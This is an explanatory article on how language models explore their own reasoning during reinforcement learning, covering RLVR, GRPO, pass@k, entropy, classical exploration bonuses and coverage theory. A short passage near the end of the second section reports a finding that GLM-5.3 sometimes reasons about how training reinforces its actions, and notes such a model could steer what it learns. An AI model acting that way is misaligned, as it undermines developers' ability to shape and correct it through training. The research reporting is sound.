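# Self-exploration in reinforcement learning for language models: how a model generates and tests its own reasoning paths

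## What does it mean for a language model to explore its own reasoning?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible continuation. Developers first train it on a large amount of human writing, which teaches it to continue text plausibly. Many then add reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards instead of copying examples. For reasoning tasks, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a checking program scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes it more likely to produce the successful attempts again. In self-exploration, the model learns this way from its own reasoning, with no worked solution from a person or another model to imitate.

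Reinforcement learning is now a common way to train language models to reason, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) calls it a foundational method for doing so. But because the model produces its own training data, it can't be rewarded for an approach it never tries.

### The model as a policy

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To answer a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps this procedure onto the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The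 policy, the rule that gives each action its probability, is the language model. Drawing the token is the only random step, because the next state is just the old text plus that token.

Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. So the same model is also a probability distribution over complete responses, and for most questions about exploration this is the handier view. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, point out that when the reward arrives only for the finished text, the problem reduces to what the field calls a contextual bandit: one choice (the response), then one payoff. If the base model, the model from which a training run starts, has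 a 3% chance of writing a certain solution, about three attempts in a hundred will contain it. Training shifts percentages like that one.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. The model computes a raw score $z_v$ for each token $v$, and the token's probability is proportional to $\exp(z_v/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at $\tau = 1$. At $\tau = 2$ they become 0.75 and 0.25, and at $\tau = 0.5$ they become roughly 0.99 and 0.01. Raising the temperature makes attempts more varied, but it flattens the probabilities for every choice, including those where only one token makes sense.

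### One training step

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, got its name from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly released family of models. A single step consists of a prompt, a batch of sampled responses, a check and an update. The prompt might be a competition problem that Clay and colleagues used in their experiments: find the number of ordered pairs of integers $(x, y)$, each between −100 and 100, that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The answer is 117.

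The current model receives the problem and writes, say, eight complete responses. Each response, called a rollout, contains a chain of thought (the reasoning text) followed by the answer. One rollout might factor the equation into $(4x - 3y)(3x + 2y) = 0$, count 51 pairs on one line and 67 on the other, subtract one because the two lines share the origin, and end at 117. Another might follow the same steps without subtracting the shared origin, and end at 118. Others might test values one at a time and miscount.

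A program called the verifier then checks each answer. It extracts the final answer, compares it with 117 and returns 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. For grade-school word problems, *Tulu 3* compared the last number in the response with the answer key and gave a reward of 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. It also included prompts that put a formal constraint on the response, and used small programs to test whether the response obeyed it. In total, it used about 30,000 prompts.

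This kind of verifier scores only the final answer, not the reasoning. The rollout that ended at 118 gets no reward even though it was nearly perfect, and a rollout that reached 117 through two mistakes that cancel out would get full reward.

### How GRPO turns scores into an update

The last part of the step changes the model's parameters. Almost all methods in use share one core, which Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, write in this simplified form:

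$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

Moving the parameters in the direction of the gradient term makes response $y$ more probable. The size of the advantage $A$ determines how far to move them, and its sign determines whether the response becomes more probable (positive) or less probable (negative).

The raw reward would be a poor choice for $A$, because a correct answer means little on a problem the model always solves and a great deal on one it nearly always fails. The method needs a baseline, an estimate of how well the model usually does on this prompt. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older standard algorithm, trains a second network to supply that estimate, typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper option, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which drops the second network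 and uses as its baseline the average reward of a whole group of attempts at the same prompt, the attempt being scored included. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose that two of the eight rollouts above reach 117 and six do not. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The two upward pushes and the six downward pushes add up to zero. (This uses the standard deviation that divides by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) spells it out. Code that divides by $G - 1$ instead gets +1.62 and −0.54, and nothing of substance changes.)

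Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so in the rollout that ended at 118, the correct factoring and the miscount both get −0.58. GRPO cannot distinguish the two within that rollout. It relies on the factoring also appearing in successful rollouts, where it gets +1.73.

The advantages depend heavily on how many of the eight succeed:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
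|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A lone success gets the largest push of all, which helps reinforce rare solutions. This is partly because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. When the sizes of all eight advantages are added up, a group with one success has about 66% of the total push of an evenly split group, compared with 44% without the division.

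The first and last rows of the table matter most for exploration. When all rewards are equal, each reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, as the formulas in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) do. All the advantages are then zero, and the eight rollouts contribute nothing to the reward part of the update. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, reports that prompts with every rollout correct become more common as training goes on, leaving fewer useful prompts in each batch. The system samples extra prompts and discards those whose groups are all right or all wrong. This keeps the discarded prompts from diluting the update, but it doesn't help with problems the model cannot yet solve, which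 need other methods.

The formula is usually combined with two methods that limit how much the model changes. The first, clipping, compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the rollout. Once the ratio has moved by more than a set fraction in the favoured direction, moving it further brings no gain. With a fraction of 0.2, a token that started at probability 0.5 has no incentive to go past 0.6 in that round. The second method penalises the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from those of a fixed reference model.

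RLVR and GRPO often appear together, but either can be used without the other, because RLVR determines where the reward comes from and GRPO determines how training uses it. *Tulu 3* used RLVR with PPO. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model, a network trained to score answers, and sampled 64 rollouts per question. GRPO is still used at the largest scale. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed it, used supervised training and then GRPO on the specialist models that it merged into its V4 series in 2026.

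### Where the idea came from

Language models have been trained on their own successful reasoning since at least 2022. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this approach because large collections of human-written reasoning, which the paper calls rationales, are expensive. The researchers started with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and a handful of worked examples. The model wrote a rationale and an answer for each question in a dataset. The researchers kept the rationales that ended in the right answer, trained the original model on them, and used the improved model to write the next batch. They repeated this until progress stopped.

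GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right when given examples in its prompt. After 16 rounds of STaR, its overall accuracy on adding numbers with up to five digits was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without written reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, STaR reached 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a model 30 times larger that was trained to answer directly.

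In this loop, the model learned nothing from questions it kept failing, so the researchers added a step called rationalization. They gave the model the correct answer as a hint, had it write a rationale leading to that answer, and then deleted the hint from the training example.

Zelikman and colleagues also showed that keeping only the successes amounts to using the policy-gradient formula above with $A$ set to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example, STaR would train on the two rollouts that reached 117 and discard the other six, while GRPO would also use those six to make what they contain less likely. Setlur and colleagues argue that lowering the probability of failed attempts itself drives exploration, because that probability must shift to other outputs. STaR also took the most probable continuation at each step instead of sampling, so each round gave one attempt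 per question and very little variety. The filtering method is now called rejection fine-tuning. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) uses this method as the comparison for GRPO, since both learn from rollouts of the model being trained and differ mainly in how they use them.

The alternative to exploration is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, in which training raises the probability of each token in solutions supplied by someone else. Its clear strength is that a demonstration can contain a method the model would never have written. In *SRFT*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that averaged 34.0% on five benchmarks before further training. Imitating solutions written by other models raised the average to 47.3%, reinforcement learning on the model's own rollouts raised it to 49.4%, and imitation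 followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 52.5%. With one base model and one set of demonstrations, the two-point gap between the single methods is weak evidence that reinforcement learning works better. The methods differed more in which token probabilities they changed. Imitation changed probabilities throughout the response, while reinforcement learning changed only a small subset.

### Two measurements: pass@k and entropy

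The usual way to find out which problems a model can solve is to let it try each one several times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made this measure standard with Codex, an OpenAI model for programming. Codex solved 28.8% of the paper's test problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

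To estimate pass@k, one generates $n$ responses, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and counts the number $c$ that are correct. Then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible $k$-sized selections that contain no correct response. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. In the group above, $n = 8$ and $c = 2$. There are 70 ways to pick four rollouts out of eight, and 15 ways to pick four out of the six wrong ones, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 ≈ 0.79, while pass@1 is 0.25. Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@4 directly from the success rate of 0.25, as $1 - 0.75^4 \approx 0.68$, underestimates it on average.

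*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the estimator assumes the samples are independent draws and $n$ is reasonably large compared with $k$. Eight rollouts are too few, since one more correct rollout would raise the estimate to 0.93 and one fewer would lower it to 0.50. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples per problem for values of $k$ up to 100.

With $k = 1$, pass@k measures how reliably the model solves a problem, and with large $k$ it measures whether the model can solve it in at least one of many attempts. Improving one can worsen the other. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since a hundred near-copies of one attempt are hardly better than one. Pass@k does not measure how many different methods led to the correct answers, so two rollouts that factor the equation in the same way count as much as two with unrelated arguments.

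Entropy measures variety at its source, in the choice of the next token. At a state $s$ it is

$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid s)\,\log \pi(v \mid s)$$

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. If one token has all the probability, the entropy is zero. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. The ceiling for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, all equally likely, would be about 11.8. Researchers usually report the average over all positions in a batch of rollouts.

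A model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, varies considerably within a chain of thought. When the model is copying out an equation, the next symbol is close to certain. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found higher entropy at words that steer or connect the argument, such as "first", "because" and "however".

Entropy also may not track whether whole rollouts differ, which is what matters for GRPO. A model could have high entropy throughout because it is choosing among synonyms, yet use the same method in every rollout. It could also have low entropy everywhere except at a single token that decides between two methods. *Search-E1* (2026), which describes a system for training models to reason with a search engine, compares entropy with three measures of the difference between rollouts in one three-billion-parameter model. All three, including the edit distance between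 the rollouts' sequences of searches, fell closely together with entropy. This supports using entropy as a rough measure of how much rollouts differ, at least in that setting.

### Across rollouts and within one

Researchers use "exploration" for two different things, which Setlur and colleagues describe as exploration "at two levels". Exploration across rollouts is the variety among separate attempts at the same problem. Exploration within a rollout happens inside a single chain of thought, as the model proposes an answer, checks it and revises it. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, call this in-context exploration. In the running example, the model would reach 118, substitute (0, 0) into both factors, find that the origin had been counted twice and correct the total to 117, all in one rollout.

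In a simple model from Setlur and colleagues, allowing several tries within one rollout gives the same chance of success as spreading those tries across separate rollouts. Suppose each try fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a rollout may contain up to $k$ tries, stopping at the first correct one. The rollout fails with probability $p^k$. With $p = 0.75$ and $k = 4$, it succeeds 68% of the time, which is also the chance that at least one of four separate one-try rollouts succeeds.

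But the sum works only because the model in this toy case recognises a right answer perfectly. Across rollouts, the model doesn't need that ability because the verifier uses an answer key to pick out the successes. Within a rollout, the model has no answer key, so it gains little from producing both 117 and 118 if it can't tell which is correct.

When a model makes several attempts within one rollout, each attempt can build on the earlier ones. Separate rollouts have no access to one another. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) observes that they differ only through random sampling, which tends to produce small variations on the answers the model is already likely to give. The paper trains a model to write several candidate answers in one rollout, so that it can make later answers different from earlier ones. But with an ordinary single reward, the variety of the candidates stopped growing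 early in training.

Exploration across rollouts ends with training unless a user chooses to sample many answers, while exploration within a rollout continues whenever the model is in use. Training links the two. When a rollout succeeds because the model checked its work, the whole rollout gets a positive advantage, including the checking. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known model that developed such habits through reinforcement learning.

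The term "self-exploration" is used even more loosely. Fu and colleagues apply it to a model's own rollouts, in contrast to demonstrations. *Self-Explore* (2024) uses nearly the same word for a narrower method. The model takes one of its own wrong solutions, writes several continuations from each step, and finds the first step from which none of them reaches the right answer. That step is then used as a negative example in further training. From here on, "self-exploration" broadly means learning from reasoning paths that the model samples itself, whether the variety is between rollouts or within them. STaR's rationalization step is a borderline case because the model writes the reasoning but is given the answer.

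## How does this differ from exploration in classical reinforcement learning?

In the training step described above, a language model explores only by drawing tokens at random from its own probabilities. Classical reinforcement learning, which developed around games, robots and gambling problems, has more deliberate methods, each with its own rule for choosing what to try next. Most of these methods work poorly on text without modification. But a language model starts with a great deal of knowledge that an agent (the system that acts and learns) lacks when it learns a video game from scratch, and this knowledge makes random sampling far more effective.

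### Two slot machines

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. Suppose machine A pays out on 40% of plays and machine B on 60%, and a player who doesn't know this wants to win as often as possible. Playing the machine with the better record so far is exploitation. Exploration uses up a play on the other machine to find out whether it really is worse.

A player who tries each machine once and then always plays the one with the better average can get stuck. If A pays on its first play and B doesn't, which happens 16% of the time, A's average stays above zero and B's stays at zero, so the player never goes back to B.

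The crudest fix is epsilon-greedy, where the player usually plays the machine with the better record but picks one at random with a small probability ε. With ε = 0.1, the player will eventually discover that B is better, but will still play A 5% of the time after that. The random picks also don't use what the player has learned, so they are as likely to land on a machine that has lost a thousand times as on one that has hardly been tried.

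Upper confidence bound methods favour machines that the player knows little about. They add a margin for uncertainty to each machine's average and play the highest total. In a common version, the score of machine $a$ is

$$\bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar r_a$ is its average payout, $n_a$ the number of times the player has tried it and $t$ the total number of plays. Say that A has paid 36 times in 90 plays and B 3 times in 10. A scores 0.40 + 0.32 = 0.72, and B scores 0.30 + 0.96 = 1.26, so the player tries B despite its worse record. If B disappoints again, its margin shrinks.

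Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson described in 1933, gets a similar effect through random draws. The player keeps a probability distribution over each machine's true payout rate, draws one rate from each distribution and plays the machine with the higher draw. With the same records, and all rates treated as equally likely at the start, the player chooses B about 30% of the time.

In the contextual-bandit view of language-model training, each possible response is an arm. Upper confidence bound methods begin by trying every arm, but there are too many possible responses for a model to generate them all.

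### Longer tasks: counts, curiosity and entropy

In a video game, a reward may come only after a long chain of actions. The usual test case is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. Even with perfect play, its rewards are hundreds of steps apart, and an agent that presses buttons at random may never reach one.

One way to encourage exploration is to add a bonus to the task's reward when the agent reaches something new. The classic bonus is $\beta/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ counts how often the agent has taken this action in this state, so the bonus on the hundredth try is a tenth of the bonus on the first. This works, with mathematical guarantees, when states recur often. But Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that in large problems an agent rarely sees the same state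 twice. Nearly all the counts are then zero, so the bonus is about the same everywhere and doesn't help the agent choose where to explore.

Their solution was the pseudo-count. A density model estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens so far. Let $\rho$ be its estimate for a screen just before the agent sees it, and $\rho'$ the estimate just after. The pseudo-count is

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

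If one more sighting barely changes the estimate, the denominator is small and the count is large. For a screen that appeared once in the last 100, plain counting gives $\rho = 1/100$ and $\rho' = 2/101$, and the formula gives exactly 1. A better density model also gives a count above zero to a new screen that resembles familiar ones. With this bonus, Bellemare and colleagues' agent learned within 50 million frames to move through 15 of the 24 rooms. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero.

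Curiosity methods base the bonus on surprise instead of a count. The agent learns to predict the results of its actions, and its prediction error becomes the bonus. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak et al., 2017) explains why the plain version fails. An agent looking at leaves in a breeze can't predict every pixel, so the error never shrinks and the agent may watch the leaves indefinitely. The standard example of this problem is a television showing static.

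To avoid it, they trained a network to work out, from two consecutive screens, which action the agent had taken. Such a network has no reason to represent the leaves, because the agent's actions don't move them. The agent then had to predict only the features $\phi$ that this network had learned, and its bonus was

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

where $\hat\phi$ is the prediction and $\eta$ sets the scale. With no reward from the game at all, the agent crossed a significant part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, repeated the experiment without outside rewards in 54 environments. Their agents did surprisingly well, but the problem with randomness remained.

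*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens, without needing to predict what happens next. A network with fixed random parameters turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers from the screens the agent has seen. The bonus is the second network's error, which is low on familiar screens and high on new ones. The correct output depends only on the current screen, so randomness in what happens next does not add to the error. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms, and the bonus alone was enough to find more than half. Most of these experiments used 1.97 billion frames of play.

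The newer bonuses may not be better. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses with the same underlying learning algorithm, and the older pseudo-count matched the recent ones on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The comparison used random network distillation without the other techniques in that method's original paper. Epsilon-greedy did poorly, although Bellemare and colleagues had noted that most practical systems still relied on it.

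Maximum-entropy methods reward variety in the agent's choices, whether or not they lead anywhere new. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t + \alpha\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\right]$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the policy and $\alpha$ sets its weight. In a one-step problem, the best policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to $\exp(r/\alpha)$. For the two slot machines with $\alpha = 0.1$, that means 88% for B and 12% for A. The agent keeps trying actions that are nearly as good as the best and almost never tries the clearly bad ones.

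The KL penalty in language-model training is closely related to the entropy bonus. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r/\beta)$. This matches the formula for the entropy bonus if the base model gives every response the same probability. The KL penalty therefore pulls the policy towards what the base model already does, rather than towards treating all options alike as an entropy bonus does.

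### What changes when the agent writes text

Each token a language model writes simply extends the text, so the next state is always predictable. The model therefore can't get stuck watching unpredictable noise, such as television static, as a curious agent can in classical reinforcement learning. But rewarding it for prediction errors wouldn't encourage exploration either, because there are no errors to reward. The model is instead uncertain about which complete texts will earn a reward. Clay and colleagues note that the next state is less predictable in conversations, because it also depends on what the user writes.

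Visit counts work even less well for text than for Atari screens. In a game, several routes may lead to the same room, and the room's count rises with each visit. A language model's state contains every token so far, so two different token sequences never lead to the same state. After the first few words, nearly every state is new, even if the model has used the same argument many times. To reward a language model for novelty, researchers must first decide what makes two pieces of reasoning different, and the adapted bonuses that Yang and colleagues list define this in different ways.

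Language models also have far more options to explore. Pathak and colleagues' agent had four actions in the shooting game *Doom* and 14 in *Super Mario Bros.* A language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens chooses among all of them at each step, so there are about $10^{5107}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Episodes can be longer too. According to Clay and colleagues, classical reinforcement learning's best-known successes involved episodes of 250 to 3,000 actions, while a long conversation may take more than 10,000 tokens.

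The reward also usually arrives only once, at the end. Clay and colleagues measured the effect of this on the ordered-pairs problem from the previous section. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, solved it 3.9% of the time before training. A reward for the final answer alone raised this to 10.2%, while partial credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%. They could build such an accurate grader because they had only one problem to grade.

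A language model can return to an earlier state more easily than an Atari agent can. When an Atari agent loses its last life, it has to play through the opening rooms again to get back to where it was. Burda and colleagues treated access to the emulator's internal state as a special aid and stressed that their method did not use it. For a language model, copying the first half of a solution restores the state exactly, and the model can then write as many different endings as the compute budget allows. It can also attempt the same problem repeatedly from the beginning, as it does in GRPO.

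The most important difference is pretraining. An agent that starts *Montezuma's Revenge* from scratch has to learn that keys open doors, while a language model's first rollouts are already grammatical and on topic, and some are correct.

### A lock with 20 switches

Suppose a lock has 20 switches, each with two positions, and opens only when all 20 are right, with no sign of progress before then. Someone who sets the switches at random succeeds on average once in $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, tries. A model that has a 90% chance of setting each switch correctly succeeds with probability $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$, or about once in 8 tries. The model has a 65% chance of producing at least one success for GRPO to reinforce in a group of eight rollouts. With random settings, that chance is less than one in 100,000.

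| Chance of the right choice at each step | Tries per success, 20 steps | Tries per success, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,048,576 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ |
| 80% | 87 | 4.9 billion |
| 90% | 8.2 | 38,000 |
| 95% | 2.8 | 169 |
| 99% | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The last column shows how quickly the advantage shrinks as length increases. Real reasoning leaves more room for error than the lock, since a problem usually has many valid solutions and a model can correct a mistake. Still, small changes in reliability per step can determine whether a model can solve a long problem.

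Novelty alone hardly helps to open a lock with 20 two-position switches and one correct combination. A person who never repeats a combination needs about 524,000 tries on average, compared with about 1,049,000 for someone who guesses at random. Visit counts help much more in a game, where the agent can see that it is making progress when it reaches a new room. If the lock clicked after each correct switch, 40 settings would always be enough to open it.

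Prior knowledge can also hurt. If the model is right 90% of the time on 19 switches but only 1% of the time on the last, it succeeds about once in 740 tries. If it is right only 30% of the time on every switch, it succeeds about once in 29 billion tries, far less often than flipping a coin for each switch would.

Clay and colleagues found the same dependence on the starting point in real models. The models had to produce one particular film quotation and were rewarded only for the whole string. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.5% of the time before reinforcement learning and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.5% to 10%. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the three, never produced it in 10,000 samples and stayed at zero. After supervised training raised its starting rate to 42.8%, the same Qwen3-8B reached 100%. One quotation is a narrow test, but this last comparison changes the starting probability while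 keeping the model's size and design the same.

### The coverage coefficient

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study this dependence mathematically. They measure data efficiency by the number of reward evaluations (verifier calls in RLVR) and computational efficiency by the number of samples drawn from the model (rollouts). In ordinary RLVR the two numbers are equal because every rollout gets a score, but a learner could also generate many responses and score only a few.

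The goal is to get close to the best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, written $\pi^\star_\beta$. The coverage coefficient compares this policy with the base model:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^\star_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which any response's probability would have to grow. A high coefficient means poor coverage. It is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the base model to get a good one by chance.

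If opening the lock earns a reward of 1 and $\beta$ is very small, the best policy opens the lock almost every time, so the coefficient is about one divided by the base model's success rate. That is about 8 for the well-informed model and about a million for the random one. The coefficient can never exceed $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, so a larger $\beta$ lowers the limit. At $\beta = 0.1$ the limit is about 22,000, but the lock is no easier to open. For the random model, moving all the probability onto the right combination would incur a penalty of $0.1 \times \ln(1{,}048{,}576) \approx 1.39$, which is more than the reward of 1. The best policy under this penalty therefore opens the lock only about 2% of the time.

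### Passive and active exploration

Passive exploration means sampling from the current policy and relying on chance to produce good responses. PPO and GRPO both explore this way. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail badly even when there are only two possible responses. The paper analyses Online DPO, which samples two responses, obtains a judgment of which is better and trains the model to favour that one. If the base model almost never gives the better response, Online DPO may not sample it for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$, by the paper's formula, more than 130,000 rounds can pass without producing a policy close to the best one. In Foster and colleagues' more general version, the amount of data the method needs is at least on the order of $\min\{C_{\text{cov}}, \exp(R_{\max}/\beta)\}$.

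Xie and colleagues propose an active alternative, XPO, which adds one term to the quantity that Online DPO minimises:

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i)$$

Here $\tilde y_i$ are responses that the base model gave in earlier rounds, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term. Minimising the term makes those responses less probable, so probability shifts to responses that the base model seldom gives. As with upper confidence bounds, the reasoning is that an untested option may be good, and trying it will either earn the reward or show that there isn't one.

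For the simple class of policies that Foster and colleagues study, the amount of data XPO needs grows roughly as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of features that describe a response and $\varepsilon$ is how far below the best policy the learner may end up. This formula can leave out the base model's coverage because responses share features, so the learner can use one response's score to infer something about others it has never scored. In the bare lock, however, a failed combination rules out only itself, so $d$ would have to be about as large as the number of combinations.

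### Why coverage still limits computation

Recognising a good response is not the same as producing one. Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound with an example in which a single hidden response earns the reward and the base model rarely gives it. A learner that can reach responses only by sampling has two options. It can search through settings of the model's parameters until it finds one that favours the hidden response, which takes a number of samples exponential in $d$. Or it can draw from the base model until the response appears, which takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ samples. When $d$ is large enough, any method that avoids scoring a sizeable share of all possible responses must therefore draw at least on the order of

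$$\min\{C_{\text{cov}},\ \exp(1/(2\beta))\}$$

samples, for a maximum reward of 1. Good coverage is unnecessary for learning from little data, but no cleverness in choosing what to score removes the need for it in computation.

XPO also has a computational problem. Its extra term makes the training objective non-convex, so step-by-step improvement may stop at a poor solution. A second theorem shows that no method can be efficient in both data and running time if it explores only by sampling from policies of the kind it is training. The proof assumes the standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time even for randomised algorithms. The theorem covers every method that explores by changing the training loss.

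SpannerSampling, the method that Foster and colleagues propose instead, uses extra computation to choose among the base model's own samples. It first draws many pairs of responses from the base model and compares the features of the two responses in each pair. If they differ in a way that the scored pairs don't yet cover, the method obtains rewards for both responses and keeps the pair. Otherwise it discards the pair without scoring it. The set of scored pairs, called the "spanner", stays small however many pairs the method draws.

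It uses these scores to estimate how each feature affects the reward. It then draws new responses from the base model and accepts each with a probability that rises with its estimated reward. Where the spanner gives the estimate too little support, it sets the estimate to zero. It scores an accepted response, updates the estimate and repeats. The number of verifier calls depends on $d$ but not on $C_{\text{cov}}$, while the number of rollouts grows in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}$, as the lower bound requires.

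But the final policy still filters the base model's output, so each answer can take about $C_{\text{cov}}$ further draws. Ordinary training, when it works, improves the model's own probabilities, so one draw is enough afterwards.

Free restarts partly solve this problem. At each switch of the random lock, the right position has probability 1/2, so the best policy needs at most to double it. Multiplying this factor over 20 switches gives the factor of a million. Foster and colleagues describe a variant that returns to partial responses and explores from there, and the work it requires depends on the factor per token instead of the factor for the whole response. It also assumes, roughly, that known features of a partial response show how promising it is, and a lock that gives no sign of progress has no such features.

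All these algorithms apply to "linear softmax" policies, which have the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\langle \theta, \phi(x,y)\rangle\right)$$

Training learns one weight for each of a fixed list of features $\phi$ and uses these weights to adjust the base model's probabilities. This resembles training only the last layer of a network. Normal training changes every layer, so the features change too, and it is no longer clear what it means for the scored responses to cover them. Foster and colleagues consider their lower bounds relevant beyond the linear case, but they don't know how to extend the algorithms to realistic networks such as transformers. The bound also describes a worst case, where only one response is good and there is no partial credit, and it doesn't apply to a learner that receives outside hints or demonstrations.

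For mathematics problems with an answer key, the limit on computation matters more than the saving in data. Checking an answer against the key takes almost no computation, while writing the rollout may take thousands of tokens, so skipping the check saves very little. Active exploration is more useful when each score takes a lot of time or money, as with human judgements or slow proof checkers.

### A learner that can think about its training

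A language model can also reason about its own training, which no Atari agent could do. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, written for the safety organisation Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that GLM-5.3 occasionally considers, unprompted, how training might reinforce its actions and so shape future models. A model that acts on such reasoning could influence what it learns by choosing what to try.

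## How does a model come to check and revise its reasoning within one attempt?

On the ordered-pairs problem, the verifier rewards only the final answer of 117, not the observation that both lines pass through the origin. Yet models trained this way often start checking their work, dropping approaches that fail and writing much longer responses.

### How a reward for the answer reaches the checking

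Suppose a model checks its work in 20% of its rollouts. It answers correctly 40% of the time when it checks and 20% of the time when it doesn't, so its overall success rate is 24%. Rollouts with a check are therefore 16 points above the average, and rollouts without one are 4 points below it. Over many groups, GRPO tends to assign positive advantages to rollouts with a check and negative advantages to the rest. This makes checking more common, even though the reward has no term for it.

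The update can't reinforce checking if the model never checks in its rollouts. If checking makes no difference to the success rate, its average advantage is zero. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a habit that appears in successful rollouts without contributing to their success can spread along with the habit that does contribute.

Responses get longer partly because checks take tokens. Failed rollouts also lengthen them. When a rollout stops at a wrong answer, the token that ended it gets a negative advantage too, which makes the model slightly more likely to continue instead of stopping.

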